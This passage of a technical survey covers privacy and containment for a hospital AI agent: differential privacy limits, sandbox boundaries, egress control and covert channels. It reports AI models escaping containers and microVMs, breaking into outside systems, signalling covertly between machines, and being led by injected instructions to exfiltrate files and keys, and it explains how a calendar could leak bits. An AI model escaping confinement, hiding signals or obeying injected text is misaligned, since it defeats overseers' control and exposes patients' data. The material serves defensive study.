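The hospital can avoid using more of its privacy budget on each answer by creating an artificial collection of documents once and letting the agent search only that. *ScoreShield* (2026) notes that this allows unlimited later retrieval, because post-processing doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. In DP-SynRAG, a system Zhang reviews, a program groups the documents by topic using noisy keyword counts and privately removes outliers. A model then writes new text that reflects each group, with a limit on how much any one document can influence each token. The privacy budget for the whole collection is ε = 10 and δ = 0.001, and further questions don't use any more, provided that the agent never goes back to the originals.

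However, the synthetic collection must preserve whatever information later questions will need. Wu and colleagues tested an earlier method, Private Evolution, and found that models using its synthetic documents often did worse than models with no documents, even at ε = 200. In one test, raising ε from 10 to 200 made the synthetic text more like the original collection but made the answers worse. They think this is because the method is designed to match the collection's overall character, not to preserve particular facts. A hospital could probably use such text to develop and test its software, but should be cautious about using it to answer clinical questions.

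In-context examples suit differential privacy better. Suppose the hospital wants the agent to write discharge letters in its house style and puts a few old letters in the prompt. Any typical letters will do, so a program can draw a small random sample, produce a few differentially private examples from it and reuse them for every later letter. *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) adds public data, which uses none of the privacy budget.

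The random sampling saves a lot of privacy budget. If each letter has a probability γ of entering the sample, a step that would use ε of the budget uses only ln(1 + γ(exp(ε) − 1)). With ε = 1 and a 1% sample, that is about 0.017. Retrieval can't save budget this way because it needs particular documents. Wu and colleagues point out that if 50 documents are relevant to a question, a 10% sample leaves about five of them.

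### The agent's own messages

In *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, Yang and Zhu (2026) consider applying the definition of differential privacy directly to the text an agent writes. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(score/*T*), where *T* is a setting called temperature that controls how random the draw is. Yang and Zhu ask how much privacy this existing randomness provides.

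They assume that changing one record changes any score by at most Δ. The term exp(score/*T*) then changes by a factor of at most exp(Δ/*T*), and so does the sum of these terms, by which the model divides to get probabilities. The two changes can reinforce each other, so each token costs at most 2Δ/*T*. By basic composition, a message of *L* tokens satisfies

ε ≤ 2Δ*L*/*T*

For a reply of 100 tokens with Δ = 1 and *T* = 1, this gives ε = 200. To bring ε down to 1, the hospital would have to raise the temperature to 200. A token that the model scored 20 points above another would then be only about 10% more likely, and the reply would be close to random words.

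Δ is also an assumption, because nothing in an ordinary model prevents one diagnosis from changing a score by 10 or more. Clipping the scores, as DP-SynRAG does, enforces a limit but restricts how much the model can learn from what it reads. Yang and Zhu tested their framework only on GPT-2, with a made-up database of security incidents and replies of two, five or ten tokens. Higher temperatures generally reduced the measured leakage, as the formula predicts, but also made the replies less informative. The work explains why ordinary randomness gives long messages so little protection, but it doesn't yet offer a usable way to protect them.

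### Fifty questions in one session

Suppose the hospital agent sends 50 queries to the private interface for a manager, each at ε = 0.1. Basic composition gives a total ε of 5, and advanced composition gives about 3.9 if the hospital accepts an extra δ of 0.00001. At 3.9, the answers together could raise an observer's odds about Maria by a factor of up to about 50, even though the last answer was as noisy as the first.

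The total privacy loss keeps growing even if the budget resets each morning. After 30 such days, the total ε is 150 by basic composition and about 34 by advanced composition. A better theorem doesn't help much when each answer has a large ε. Zhang calculates that a hundred answers at ε = 1 add up to about 83.5 under the tightest general rule, compared with 100 by simple addition. At ε = 5 or more per answer, the difference is negligible.

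Agents make the number of queries harder to control because they decide how many to send. An agent may break a manager's one question into twelve queries, then retry three that failed. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) fixes the number of private calls in advance and counts every one, including failures and retries. In its example, an agent drafts four prompts from a user's history, with up to eight attempts at each. The 32 calls use 0.025 of the privacy budget each, or 0.8 in total, and choosing the best draft uses another 0.30. Reading the history has a separate budget. If the agent reaches the limit early, it uses a standard public prompt in place of each missing draft.

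Memory extends the problem across sessions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists one user's health data appearing in another user's session among the critical failures of agents. If the agent's notes contain only noisy answers, the hospital has already counted those answers against its privacy budget, and the agent can reuse them without further privacy loss. If a note comes from a raw record, any later message that draws on it may reveal something new about that patient, perhaps months after people have forgotten where the note came from. The hospital then has to add noise when the agent writes the note or count each later use against the privacy budget. Lahjouji and Colaco found no mechanism that can delete data once an agent has written it to memory or to a search index.

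If the hospital runs several agents, it needs one ledger for all of them. If a research agent, a billing agent and a planning agent each stay within ε = 5 on the same records, the total for each patient could reach 15. The agents may also pass raw data to each other in messages that no ledger records. Yang and Zhu leave this case to future work. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a wider problem, which they call the most important technical gap in the field. An agent's steps may each have some protection, such as a privacy budget on one and an access rule on another, but nobody has a way to combine these into a guarantee for the whole task.

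A shared limit on tool calls can leak information. *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026) considers a service that divides a fixed number of tool calls among its users. When few calls remain, everyone gets shallower searches. A malicious user who notices fewer tool calls than usual can infer that somebody else is using the service heavily, without seeing any of that person's data.

### Naming one patient's clinic

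Better engineering can reduce many of these costs, but one limit follows from the definition itself. Suppose the agent has to say which of two clinics Maria attends, epilepsy or kidney, and must be right at least 90% of the time whichever it is. Let *D* be the dataset where her record says epilepsy and *D′* the same dataset with kidney instead. They differ in one person's data, so they are neighbours. The agent answers "epilepsy" with a probability of at least 0.9 on *D* and at most 0.1 on *D′*. With δ = 0, the definition requires

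0.9 ≤ exp(ε) × 0.1

so exp(ε) is at least 9, and ε is at least ln 9, or about 2.2.

The limit gets much worse with more choices. Suppose there are 1,000 clinics and Maria attends clinic 1. The agent names one of the other 999 at most 10% of the time, so there must be at least one, say clinic 2, that it names with a probability of at most 0.1/999. But if Maria's record said clinic 2, the agent would have to name it at least 90% of the time. Therefore exp(ε) is at least 0.9 × 999/0.1 = 8,991, and ε is at least about 9.1. In general, for *G* clinics and accuracy *p*,

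ε ≥ ln(*p*(*G* − 1)/(1 − *p*))

The table turns the formula round and gives the highest accuracy that each ε allows.

| ε | Two clinics | 1,000 clinics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 13% |
| 9.1 | 99.99% | 90% |

At ε = 0.1, which worked well for counting epilepsy patients, the agent would send almost everyone to the wrong clinic. A better algorithm or a larger model cannot change this. Some systems count only adding or removing a record as a single change, so replacing Maria's record takes two changes and the minimum values of ε halve, to about 1.1 and 4.6. The lower values come from a different definition of a single change and give Maria no extra protection.

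The proof requires the agent to be right whichever clinic is the true one. If nine in ten patients attend the same clinic, an agent can be right 90% of the time by always naming it, without looking at anybody's record. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) proves that no mechanism can prevent guesses based on such patterns, such as guessing a salary from a job title. It also proves an upper limit on how well an attacker can infer a person's data from a privately trained model. For two options, this limit gives the same 2.2 as the direct proof above. For 1,000 options it gives only about 2.9, so the direct proof is much stronger there.

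A booking agent is meant to use one person's data, so the hospital can't make its output strongly differentially private. The same is true when an agent looks up a test result, checks an allergy or summarises a patient's history.

### What is one record in free text?

Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, criticise the use of differential privacy for prompts, the text that people send to an outside model. Programs protect a prompt by randomly changing it so that the result could plausibly have come from many different originals. Ganesh and colleagues object that language has no natural unit to protect. If the unit is a whole conversation, the random changes ruin the text, and if it is a word, readers can usually infer the secret from the surrounding words.

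The researchers add that the guarantee hides only the differences between neighbouring prompts, meaning those the program treats as similar. Suppose a user asks about a drug and the program replaces its name with that of a similar drug. The provider can't be sure which drug the user takes but can still make a good guess at the illness. Programs usually judge similarity by comparing numerical representations of the text, which may not match what people mean by similar. None of the 11 public tools for prompt privacy that the researchers found used differential privacy, although it is common in research papers.

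The meaning of ε also varies between methods. *Profile-DP* (2026) compares several methods for protecting text and shows that some count ε for each token, others for each editing operation, and others for each value or sequence. A total budget of 10 leaves only 0.05 for each token in a 200-token text, while a method that spends 10 on each of five values about a patient has a total of 50.

Lahjouji and Colaco give differential privacy a narrower role, recommending it for releases that combine many records and other tools for most other leaks. This can serve as a reply to Ganesh and colleagues, though their point about prompts still stands. A count of epilepsy patients has a clear unit, the patient, and doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. But a model can't usefully answer Maria's question about her own medicine without knowing which medicine it is, so the limit on accuracy applies in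 full. It is therefore sensible to use differential privacy for aggregates but not to rely on it for individual messages.

Private retrieval can work by aggregating notes when many contain the answer, as with a common side effect, but it should fail when only one does, as with Maria's latest potassium level. Another problem, which Zhang points out, is that these systems protect single documents, while a patient may have many. For a patient with 20 records, a guarantee of ε = 10 per document becomes ε = 200 for the person. If the per-document guarantee also includes a δ of 0.0001, two documents push the converted δ above 1, and the formula then guarantees nothing. Merging each patient's notes into one document would remove the need for this conversion, but the program would then retrieve whole medical histories instead of relevant pages. Even then, Maria's guarantee would not cover the note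 in her brother's file that says she has epilepsy.

### Who receives the information

When the agent tells Maria which clinic she attends, it reveals her data almost perfectly, but nobody has reason to complain unless it also tells someone like her employer. The probabilities in the definition are the same whether the agent tells Maria or her employer, because ε does not depend on who receives the output.

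Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity starts from this difference. It judges a flow of information by whether its sender, recipient, subject, type and terms fit the norms of the setting. A cardiologist should get Maria's exact heart readings, and added noise could harm her.

Chaudhuri's team tested a related principle, data minimisation, which requires an agent to use sensitive information only when a task needs it. An agent that files a user's taxes should use their social security number, but one that files travel expenses should not. On the team's benchmark, AgentDAM, agents leaked a lot of irrelevant sensitive information, and written instructions in the system prompt did not help much. Lee and colleagues had more success with written policies in their clinical test, at least with some models. However, they measured needless access to identities, not leaks in general, and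 both results are far from a guarantee that a hospital could rely on.

Turning contextual integrity into a guarantee is difficult because somebody has to write down the norms. Ganesh and colleagues note that most attempts take a fixed set of rules from laws, surveys or the researchers' own judgement. Fixed rules miss much of the theory, since norms differ between settings and change over time. A law may also permit a disclosure that patients would consider a betrayal. Ganesh and colleagues recommend separate systems for separate uses, such as a health assistant that keeps its data apart from everything else. Norms are easier to write down for a hospital than for a general chatbot, because a hospital has fewer kinds of recipient and already has rules about most of them. It can at least specify that test results go to the patient and the treating team, and have software check the recipient.

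### What the agent does

Hahn and Alva (2026), in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, describe the risk of agents as one of delegated action, where the system may decide for itself what data it needs, move that data into another setting and act before the user understands what has happened. Differential privacy limits how strongly an agent's output can depend on one person's data. It does not limit which tools the agent calls or what the agent changes with them, or distinguish helpful actions from harmful ones. For example, an agent that cancels every appointment in the calendar, whatever the patients' records contain, satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.

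## How does a sandbox confine an agent, and how firmly?

To limit what its agent does, the hospital can put a checking program between the agent and everything the agent might affect, and have that program block whatever nobody has permitted. James Anderson described this idea in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. He called the checker a reference monitor and gave it three requirements:

- It checks every access, so that there is no way round it.
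- The programs it controls cannot tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

An instruction in the agent's prompt meets none of these requirements, since it changes only what the model tends to do.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) applies the same thinking to agents. An operating system treats its users as untrusted, so their programs have to request files and connections through system calls, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks each request. The paper treats the model as the untrusted user and its tools as the system calls, so the software that runs the tools should check each request as the kernel does. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents that people install on their own computers. In all four, the code that checked access to files ran with the same privileges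 as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text processing could tamper with the file checks too.

### One command, step by step

Suppose a manager asks how many patients over 60 missed a diabetes check. The agent writes a short program to count them from an extract of the records. But one of the notes it has read contains an injected instruction, so the program also tries to upload the extract to an outside address. In a typical sandbox on a Linux server, the following happens:

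1. **The model writes a tool call** that contains the program. This is only text and has no effect yet.
2. **The agent software starts the program in the sandbox**, under restrictions that the program cannot lift.
3. **The program asks the kernel to open the extract.** A seccomp filter, which lists the system calls that a program may make, allows this type of call.
4. **The kernel looks for the file.** Namespaces give the program its own view of the machine's files, processes and network, and anything outside that view does not exist for it. Landlock, another Linux feature, limits which of the visible files it may read or change. The extract is among them, so the program reads it.
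5. **The program asks for a connection to the outside address.** The only route out of its network namespace leads to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards approved traffic. The address is not on the hospital's list, so the proxy refuses.
6. **The program prints the count**, and the agent passes it on to the manager.

The kernel performs most of these checks, so a program that exploits a flaw in the kernel can switch them off. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, and about 3,500 vulnerabilities in it were published over two recent years. Linux falls far short of Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the checker, although researchers have proved important properties of much smaller kernels.

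### What the agent's program shares with the host

Engineers can reduce this dependence by giving the agent's program less contact with the host, the machine that the sandbox runs on. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts sandboxes by where their boundary lies. Namespaces, seccomp, Landlock and Apple's Seatbelt are rules that the host's kernel enforces. Containers, the usual way of packaging software for servers, rely on such rules.

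WebAssembly puts the boundary in a language runtime, the software that executes a program. Browsers use WebAssembly to run code from websites. A WebAssembly program can address only its own block of memory and cannot make system calls. It can only call the functions that the runtime provides, so it cannot open a file unless the runtime provides a function for doing so.

gVisor, which Google developed, is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program on the host. It intercepts the system calls of the agent's program and handles most of them itself. A few still lead to calls to the host's kernel, but gVisor makes those calls and the agent's program does not.

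A virtual machine goes further and runs a complete guest kernel, which the processor keeps apart from the host. A program called a virtual machine monitor simulates the guest's disk and other devices. A microVM, such as Amazon's Firecracker, leaves out most of these devices. Firecracker has about 85,000 lines of code, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than Linux, but it still relies on parts of the host's Linux kernel.

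The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The table compares it across the boundaries.

| Boundary | Shared with the host | Trusted computing base, besides the processor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The kernel, except for what the rules block | The host kernel and the rules | Almost no delay, but detailed rules to write |
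| WebAssembly | The kernel, through functions that the runtime provides | The runtime, its functions and the host kernel | Much existing software needs converting |
| gVisor | The kernel, through a short list of calls | gVisor and the parts of the host kernel it uses | Slower system calls, and some software does not run |
| MicroVM | A few simulated devices | The monitor and the parts of the host kernel it uses | Memory for a second kernel, and a short start-up time |
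| Full virtual machine | Many simulated devices | The same, with much more device code | More memory and a slower start |

Prasakis accepts that containers isolate less well than microVMs but thinks containers are harder to compare with Seatbelt, because the answer depends on the type of attack. He also surveyed 80 people, mostly from his own networks, and found that fewer than 40% of those who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He treats this result as anecdotal, but it suggests that inconvenience can matter as much as the strength of the boundary.

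### Measuring real products

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) installed five sandbox products on one Linux server with default settings and measured them in six ways. They assumed an operator runs hostile code on its own machines. They left out attacks between customers of a cloud service and attacks that exploit the physical behaviour of the processor.

The table shows some of their results. The second column shows how many kernel features a sandboxed program could reach, out of 14 that attackers have exploited. The third shows how many of 28 checks revealed something about the real machine, such as a disk's serial number. The fourth gives the number of flaws published over two years, with the number that could help a program escape in brackets.

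| Product and boundary | Risky features in reach | Host details revealed | Published flaws | Age of the installed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 5 | 2 | 3 (0) | Current |
| E2B (Firecracker microVM) | 7 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox (libkrun microVM) | 11 | 0 | 0 | Current |
| Daytona (container) | 11 | 10 | 4 (4) | Current |
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor microVM) | 12 | 1 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for more than 471 days |

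As expected, the container revealed the most about its host, because it shares the host's kernel. Two microVMs did no better than the container in the second column, but this understates their protection. An attacker who defeats the kernel inside a microVM controls only the guest and still has to get through the monitor to reach the host.

A small attack surface does not mean that the remaining code is sound. Firecracker's filter allows only 55 types of system call, the fewest that the researchers measured, yet both of its published flaws could help a program escape. libkrun has no published flaws, but that may only mean that few people have looked. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of its security and no public fuzzing (automated testing with huge numbers of malformed inputs).

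Of the five, only gVisor had continuous public fuzzing. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had written 18 fuzzing tests, but their automatic checks compiled the tests and never ran them. An outside auditor later found a serious flaw by hand in a component that one of these tests covered. Companies may also fuzz their software privately, which the public record would not show.

The largest differences came from how quickly products adopted fixes. The developers of the underlying engines almost always released a fix by the day they disclosed a flaw, and gVisor's developers usually did so months earlier. But the self-hosted version of E2B had used the same Firecracker release for 399 days, and Arrakis had missed 12 releases of Cloud Hypervisor, including fixes for two serious flaws. Daytona has the weakest type of boundary but installed a current version. However, its settings prevented operators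 from adding five of the seven extra Linux protections that the researchers considered.

A hospital that buys a microVM product for its strong boundary could therefore run it for months with a published flaw. The hospital should ask the vendor which type of boundary the product uses and how soon fixes reach customers.

### Controlling the way out

Prasakis distinguishes the boundary between a sandbox and its host, which protects the host from the agent, from the boundary between a sandbox and other machines. The second boundary protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and protects outsiders from the agent. It is at least as important for the hospital, because the agent needs patient records inside the sandbox to do its work. Even a perfect virtual machine would not protect those records if it had an open internet connection.

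Egress control restricts where an agent's network traffic can go, using rules enforced outside the agent. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox built around such rules. Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The microVM can communicate only through a few channels that host software controls, and its network requests go to a proxy on the host.

The proxy compares each requested destination with an approved list. If the destination is not on the list, a person on the host has up to two minutes to approve it, and nothing inside the microVM can give that approval. The proxy looks up the destination's address itself and refuses internal addresses, even if someone listed them by mistake. It then checks that an encrypted connection is for the destination the agent requested. A separate program, which the agent cannot reach, signs a record of each decision.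 The sandbox does not run without this program, so an attacker cannot avoid the checks by crashing it.

This comes close to meeting Anderson's first requirement for the network, because the agent's program has no other route out. The complete system passed all 13 of the developer's tests. Fuzzing found nine defects in the code that handles untrusted input, and the developer fixed them. The first version does not yet use an extra layer of confinement that Firecracker offers.

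The agent can't leak passwords and access keys that stay outside the sandbox, but it still needs to use them. In Ghosh's design, the microVM holds only placeholders. The proxy on the host replaces a placeholder with the real key only when the agent contacts the service that the key belongs to, such as a mail service. The proxy also removes the key from any reply it inspects.

Keeping the key outside the sandbox prevents a hijacked agent from stealing it, but the agent can still send mail through the hospital's account while its session lasts. Ghosh also notes that the proxy controls whom the agent contacts but not what it sends, so data can still leave through an approved service.

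### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of three products, depending on where the agent runs and how well users can judge its actions.

The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's own machines, in a gVisor container whose file system lasts for one session. The agent cannot reach the user's computer. This greatly limits the harm it can do, but also its usefulness, since it has no lasting workspace. Anthropic's main concern here was to protect its own systems and keep customers isolated from each other.

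**A process sandbox on the user's computer.** Claude Code, a coding agent, needs access to a programmer's files and tools. At first it could read files freely but asked permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users soon approved these requests with little thought, so Anthropic added a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap, a namespace-based tool, on Linux. The agent can now read files, change those in its workspace and run commands without asking, but it has no network access by default. After this change, permission requests fell by 84%.

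That figure measures interruptions, not how carefully people judged the remaining requests. But the sandbox makes many approvals unnecessary by limiting the harm the agent can do without them. Anthropic also offers a mode in which a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. This model misses about 17% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted, so Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox, not instead of one.

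Claude Code shows how hard it is to check every access. A process outside the sandbox determines whether the restrictions apply to each command, so a persuasive injected instruction or a careless approval can lead it to run a command without them. A check can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project, and it fixed them by asking for that agreement earlier.

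Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge technical commands, so Anthropic gave it a fixed boundary. It runs in a full virtual machine on the user's computer, which can access only the folders the user has chosen. Each folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine, which receives a temporary key with fewer permissions that Anthropic can cancel separately. Two of the six isolation mechanisms work outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would hold even if the agent took complete control of the virtual machine.

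This design caused two practical problems. The agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, so the whole product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's control loop to the host and kept only code execution inside, a change it says made little difference to security. Isolation also hid the agent from companies' security software. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but they can't watch the agent live with their usual tools.

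The hospital agent is more like Cowork than Claude Code because receptionists, like other office workers, have little reason to understand commands. A virtual machine with fixed limits would suit them better than repeated permission requests.

### What the sandbox guarantees

For the hospital, the guarantee could read as follows. No program in the agent's sandbox can read or change a file, reach a network address or use a system function that the hospital has not granted. This holds against anyone who can write text that the agent reads, and against the model itself, under three assumptions:

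- **Correct configuration.** The rules grant what the hospital meant to grant and nothing more.
- **No exploitable flaw in the trusted computing base.** The boundary, the proxy and everything they rely on work correctly against the attacks that the agent can mount.
- **No less protected service within reach.** An agent cannot take over any service it is allowed to contact and use that service's wider access.

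Suppose the appointments calendar runs on an old server that also stores payroll files. The sandbox has to let the agent contact the calendar. If the agent can take control of the server through a flaw in the calendar software, it can read the payroll files, even if the sandbox's rules are correct and its own software has no flaws.

The guarantee also doesn't cover harmful use of access the hospital has granted. An agent with full access to the calendar can still cancel every appointment. The hospital can prevent this by granting narrower access, such as a calendar tool that can create appointments but cannot cancel them. Cowork can similarly let an agent write files but not delete them.

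### Failures in 2026

In 2026, researchers and companies reported failures of all three assumptions:

- In a test called SandboxEscapeBench, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, found that leading models could break out of containers with known weaknesses that the researchers had planted, most reliably when the weakness was a configuration error.
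- In July, OpenAI models undergoing security tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), four other services, because a less protected service within their reach had flaws that nobody knew about.
- On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached the public internet because of an error in the configuration of its network controls, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the first alert, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

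### OpenAI's new training environment

OpenAI changed its training environment in stages after July. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stricter isolation and a two-week pause in some training. After the September incident, the company stopped its most advanced training for 11 days. On 23 October, it described a rebuilt environment in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

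**Offline training.** According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, OpenAI's most advanced models now search and browse a stored copy of the web during training, with no live access. The controls no longer need to separate permitted websites from forbidden ones, which removes many opportunities for error. OpenAI intends to keep this rule until it has better safeguards. The isolation is not complete, because some tests need outside connections to run and for staff to monitor them. On 9 October, Anthropic also cut live internet access for its internal evaluations.

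A hospital could copy part of this approach by giving the agent a stored copy of its drug reference and the software packages it needs, and removing general web access. But the agent has to send mail and book appointments, so it can't work entirely offline.

OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any model-written code and for software that a model's output could compromise. It designed the network controls so that taking over one workload, or one service that supports it, is not enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced accounts' permanent permissions. These changes address the assumption about less protected services. That assumption is hard to guarantee for every service, but it matters less when each service can reach very little.

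Extra layers help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two layers has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is the best case. If both layers use the same proxy software, a single flaw could make both fail, and the chance is close to one in 100 again. An agent that keeps searching for weaknesses also makes failures less independent, because it can use what it gains from breaching the first layer to attack the second.

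OpenAI continuously tested the new environment by having teams of its strongest models attack it, including an upcoming model built for cybersecurity. Constantin reports that the models tried to get online, cross internal security boundaries and pass messages between tasks that should have been separate. The attacks used hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents escaped from microVMs, and others found hidden ways to send signals between separate machines.

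OpenAI sent fixes to the developers of Linux, gVisor and two other widely used isolation projects, and added monitoring for the hidden signals. It said its agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about. It is also automating such attacks so that models can test the boundaries continuously. Continuous testing matters because every software update can introduce a new flaw, and each new model may find flaws that earlier ones missed.

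OpenAI backs up these boundaries with monitoring, and estimated in August that this would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The September run continued for much longer than 30 minutes. Monitoring can limit the harm from a failed sandbox only if a person or an automated system stops the agent in time.

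### Configuration errors or inadequate boundaries?

Anthropic's experience supports the view that sandboxes fail mostly because people set them up incorrectly. In May 2026, it wrote that the standard components in its products had held, including gVisor, system-call filters and the software that runs virtual machines. The flaws were in parts it had built around them. It therefore advises engineers to rely on components that have survived years of attack and to be wary of their own additions. The September incident and the configuration errors that models reliably exploited in SandboxEscapeBench also fit this view.

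OpenAI's October tests are the best evidence that ordinary virtual machines are no longer enough. Its agents escaped from microVMs by combining flaws in the software itself, without needing a configuration error. The July incident also involved unknown flaws, in an environment that OpenAI had tested and validated, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). Andronchik and Lokhmakov add that two of the three microVM engines they studied had flaws disclosed in 2026 that could help a program escape.

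Marchand and colleagues planted every weakness in SandboxEscapeBench, so the results show what models can do with a flawed container but give little evidence of how often a well-maintained one has flaws. The models they first tested solved none of the hardest tasks, but Claude Mythos Preview had saturated the test within two months of publication. A judgement based on an older model's failures can therefore quickly become outdated.

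OpenAI's evidence is newer than Anthropic's and hard to dismiss. A microVM should no longer be the only boundary around the most capable models, particularly when they have a large computing budget and a reason to escape. But OpenAI notes that its research settings differ from its customers' settings, since models in development may not have finished their safety training. After the July incident, it found that the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a test based on the same tasks. That is no guarantee, but it makes the July incident a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would try to escape.

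Wrong settings, outdated software and overly broad access are probably still the greater dangers for a hospital that uses a released model. This may not last, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Nobody in this debate suggests giving up sandboxes, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, still lists them as the safeguard for models during research.

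The hospital can prepare for an escape by running the agent's microVM on a machine that holds nothing else of value and enforcing the network rules on a different machine. An agent that broke out would then find little else to steal and would still have to get past the network rules to reach the internet, but it would still have the patient records the hospital had given it.

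## What can leave a sandbox that is working as designed?

The hospital agent has to send information out to do its work. It sends appointment letters to patients and figures to managers, and the mail service and calendar receive whatever it writes to them. Egress control can restrict the agent to these destinations, but it treats an appointment reminder and a copy of Maria's medical record the same if both go to the mail service. It also doesn't account for purpose, so it lets the agent send Maria's test result to a doctor whether the doctor needs it to treat her or is just curious because she is a neighbour.

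Some people already use agents to summarise their email, and others use agents to write social media posts. Mitchell told the Institute for Security and Technology that an agent that did both could publish something a friend had written in confidence, along with invented details that sound plausible because the rest is true. This could happen without an attacker or a breach of the sandbox, because the owner gave the agent access to both the mailbox and the social media account. Mitchell also worried that private medical information could end up where another agent, such as one used in hiring, would find it.

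### Two losses at Anthropic

Anthropic has described a real case in which the "sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." Outsiders reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude Cowork send a user's other files to a stranger's account. The files left through Anthropic's own service, which has to be on the approved list because the product can't work without it.

Anthropic now thinks of each entry on its approved list as a grant of capability, where it used to think of the list as a filter on destinations, because approving an address lets the agent use every function available there, including ones nobody had in mind. If the hospital approves a mail provider, for example, it allows mail to anyone in the world, and perhaps file sharing and automatic forwarding too. Anthropic's fix was to let through only requests that carry the session's own key, so the agent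 can use the service only as its actual user.

The other loss came in the internal exercise where Claude followed a planted harmful step and sent access keys to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. An employee had started the task, so Anthropic's screening models had nothing unusual to detect, and the company thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. It concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, by keeping the keys out of reach or blocking the address. Ordinary egress control could therefore have prevented this loss, although it did not prevent the one through the approved service.

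### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson described the general difficulty of running an untrusted program on secret data without letting it pass anything on to anyone else. Blocking the program's files and messages isn't enough, because it may also have covert channels, which are ways of sending information that nobody designed for communication. One of Lampson's examples was a program's effect on the load of a shared computer. The program can send a signal by alternating between heavy work and idleness, and another program can read it by measuring how fast its own work runs.

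The hospital's calendar could also become a covert channel. Suppose the agent often has to choose between two equally good appointments, and outsiders can see which ones are still free. The agent could book the earlier one to send a 1 and the later one to send a 0. Each booking would look normal but reveal one bit, so 100 such bookings a day would reveal 100 bits.

A random 12-character password drawn from the 94 characters on a keyboard contains 12 × log₂(94), or about 79, bits. One yes-or-no fact about each of the 10,000 patients, such as whether they have HIV, takes 10,000 bits. If a full record has 50,000 characters of 8 bits each, all 10,000 records take 4 billion bits. The table shows how long each would take to leak through the calendar and through a faster channel.

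| What leaks | Size in bits | At 100 bits a day | At one bit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A password | 79 | Less than a day | 79 seconds |
| One yes or no per patient | 10,000 | 100 days | Under 3 hours |
| All the full records | 4 billion | About 110,000 years | About 127 years |

Compressing the records would shorten the time in the last row several times over, but an attacker would still wait decades. A slow channel therefore doesn't threaten the whole database, but it can leak a password or one sensitive fact about every patient. The hospital can keep passwords out of the sandbox and have the calendar software choose between equally good appointments by a fixed rule.

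Engineers traditionally deal with covert channels by listing them and reducing how much each can carry. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, warn that this may not be enough for agents that act more strategically and communicate in more complex ways. The hidden signals that OpenAI's agents found between separate machines suggest the warning is justified.

### Labels that travel with the data

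Covert channels are slow, but an approved mail service can carry the whole database in minutes. To control what goes through it, the hospital needs to know what each message contains and where its contents came from. Information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning described mathematically in 1976, tracks this by labelling data and passing the labels on to anything derived from it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes the two usual types of label. A confidentiality label specifies "who may observe this data", and an integrity label records "what sources influenced this data".

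*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives exact rules for combining labels. The confidentiality label can be a set of permitted readers, in which case anything derived from two items may go only to people permitted to read both. For example, suppose Maria and Tom have different doctors. If Maria, her doctor and reception may read Maria's record, and Tom, his doctor and reception may read Tom's, then only reception may read a summary of both. For integrity, the result is trusted only if every input was trusted.

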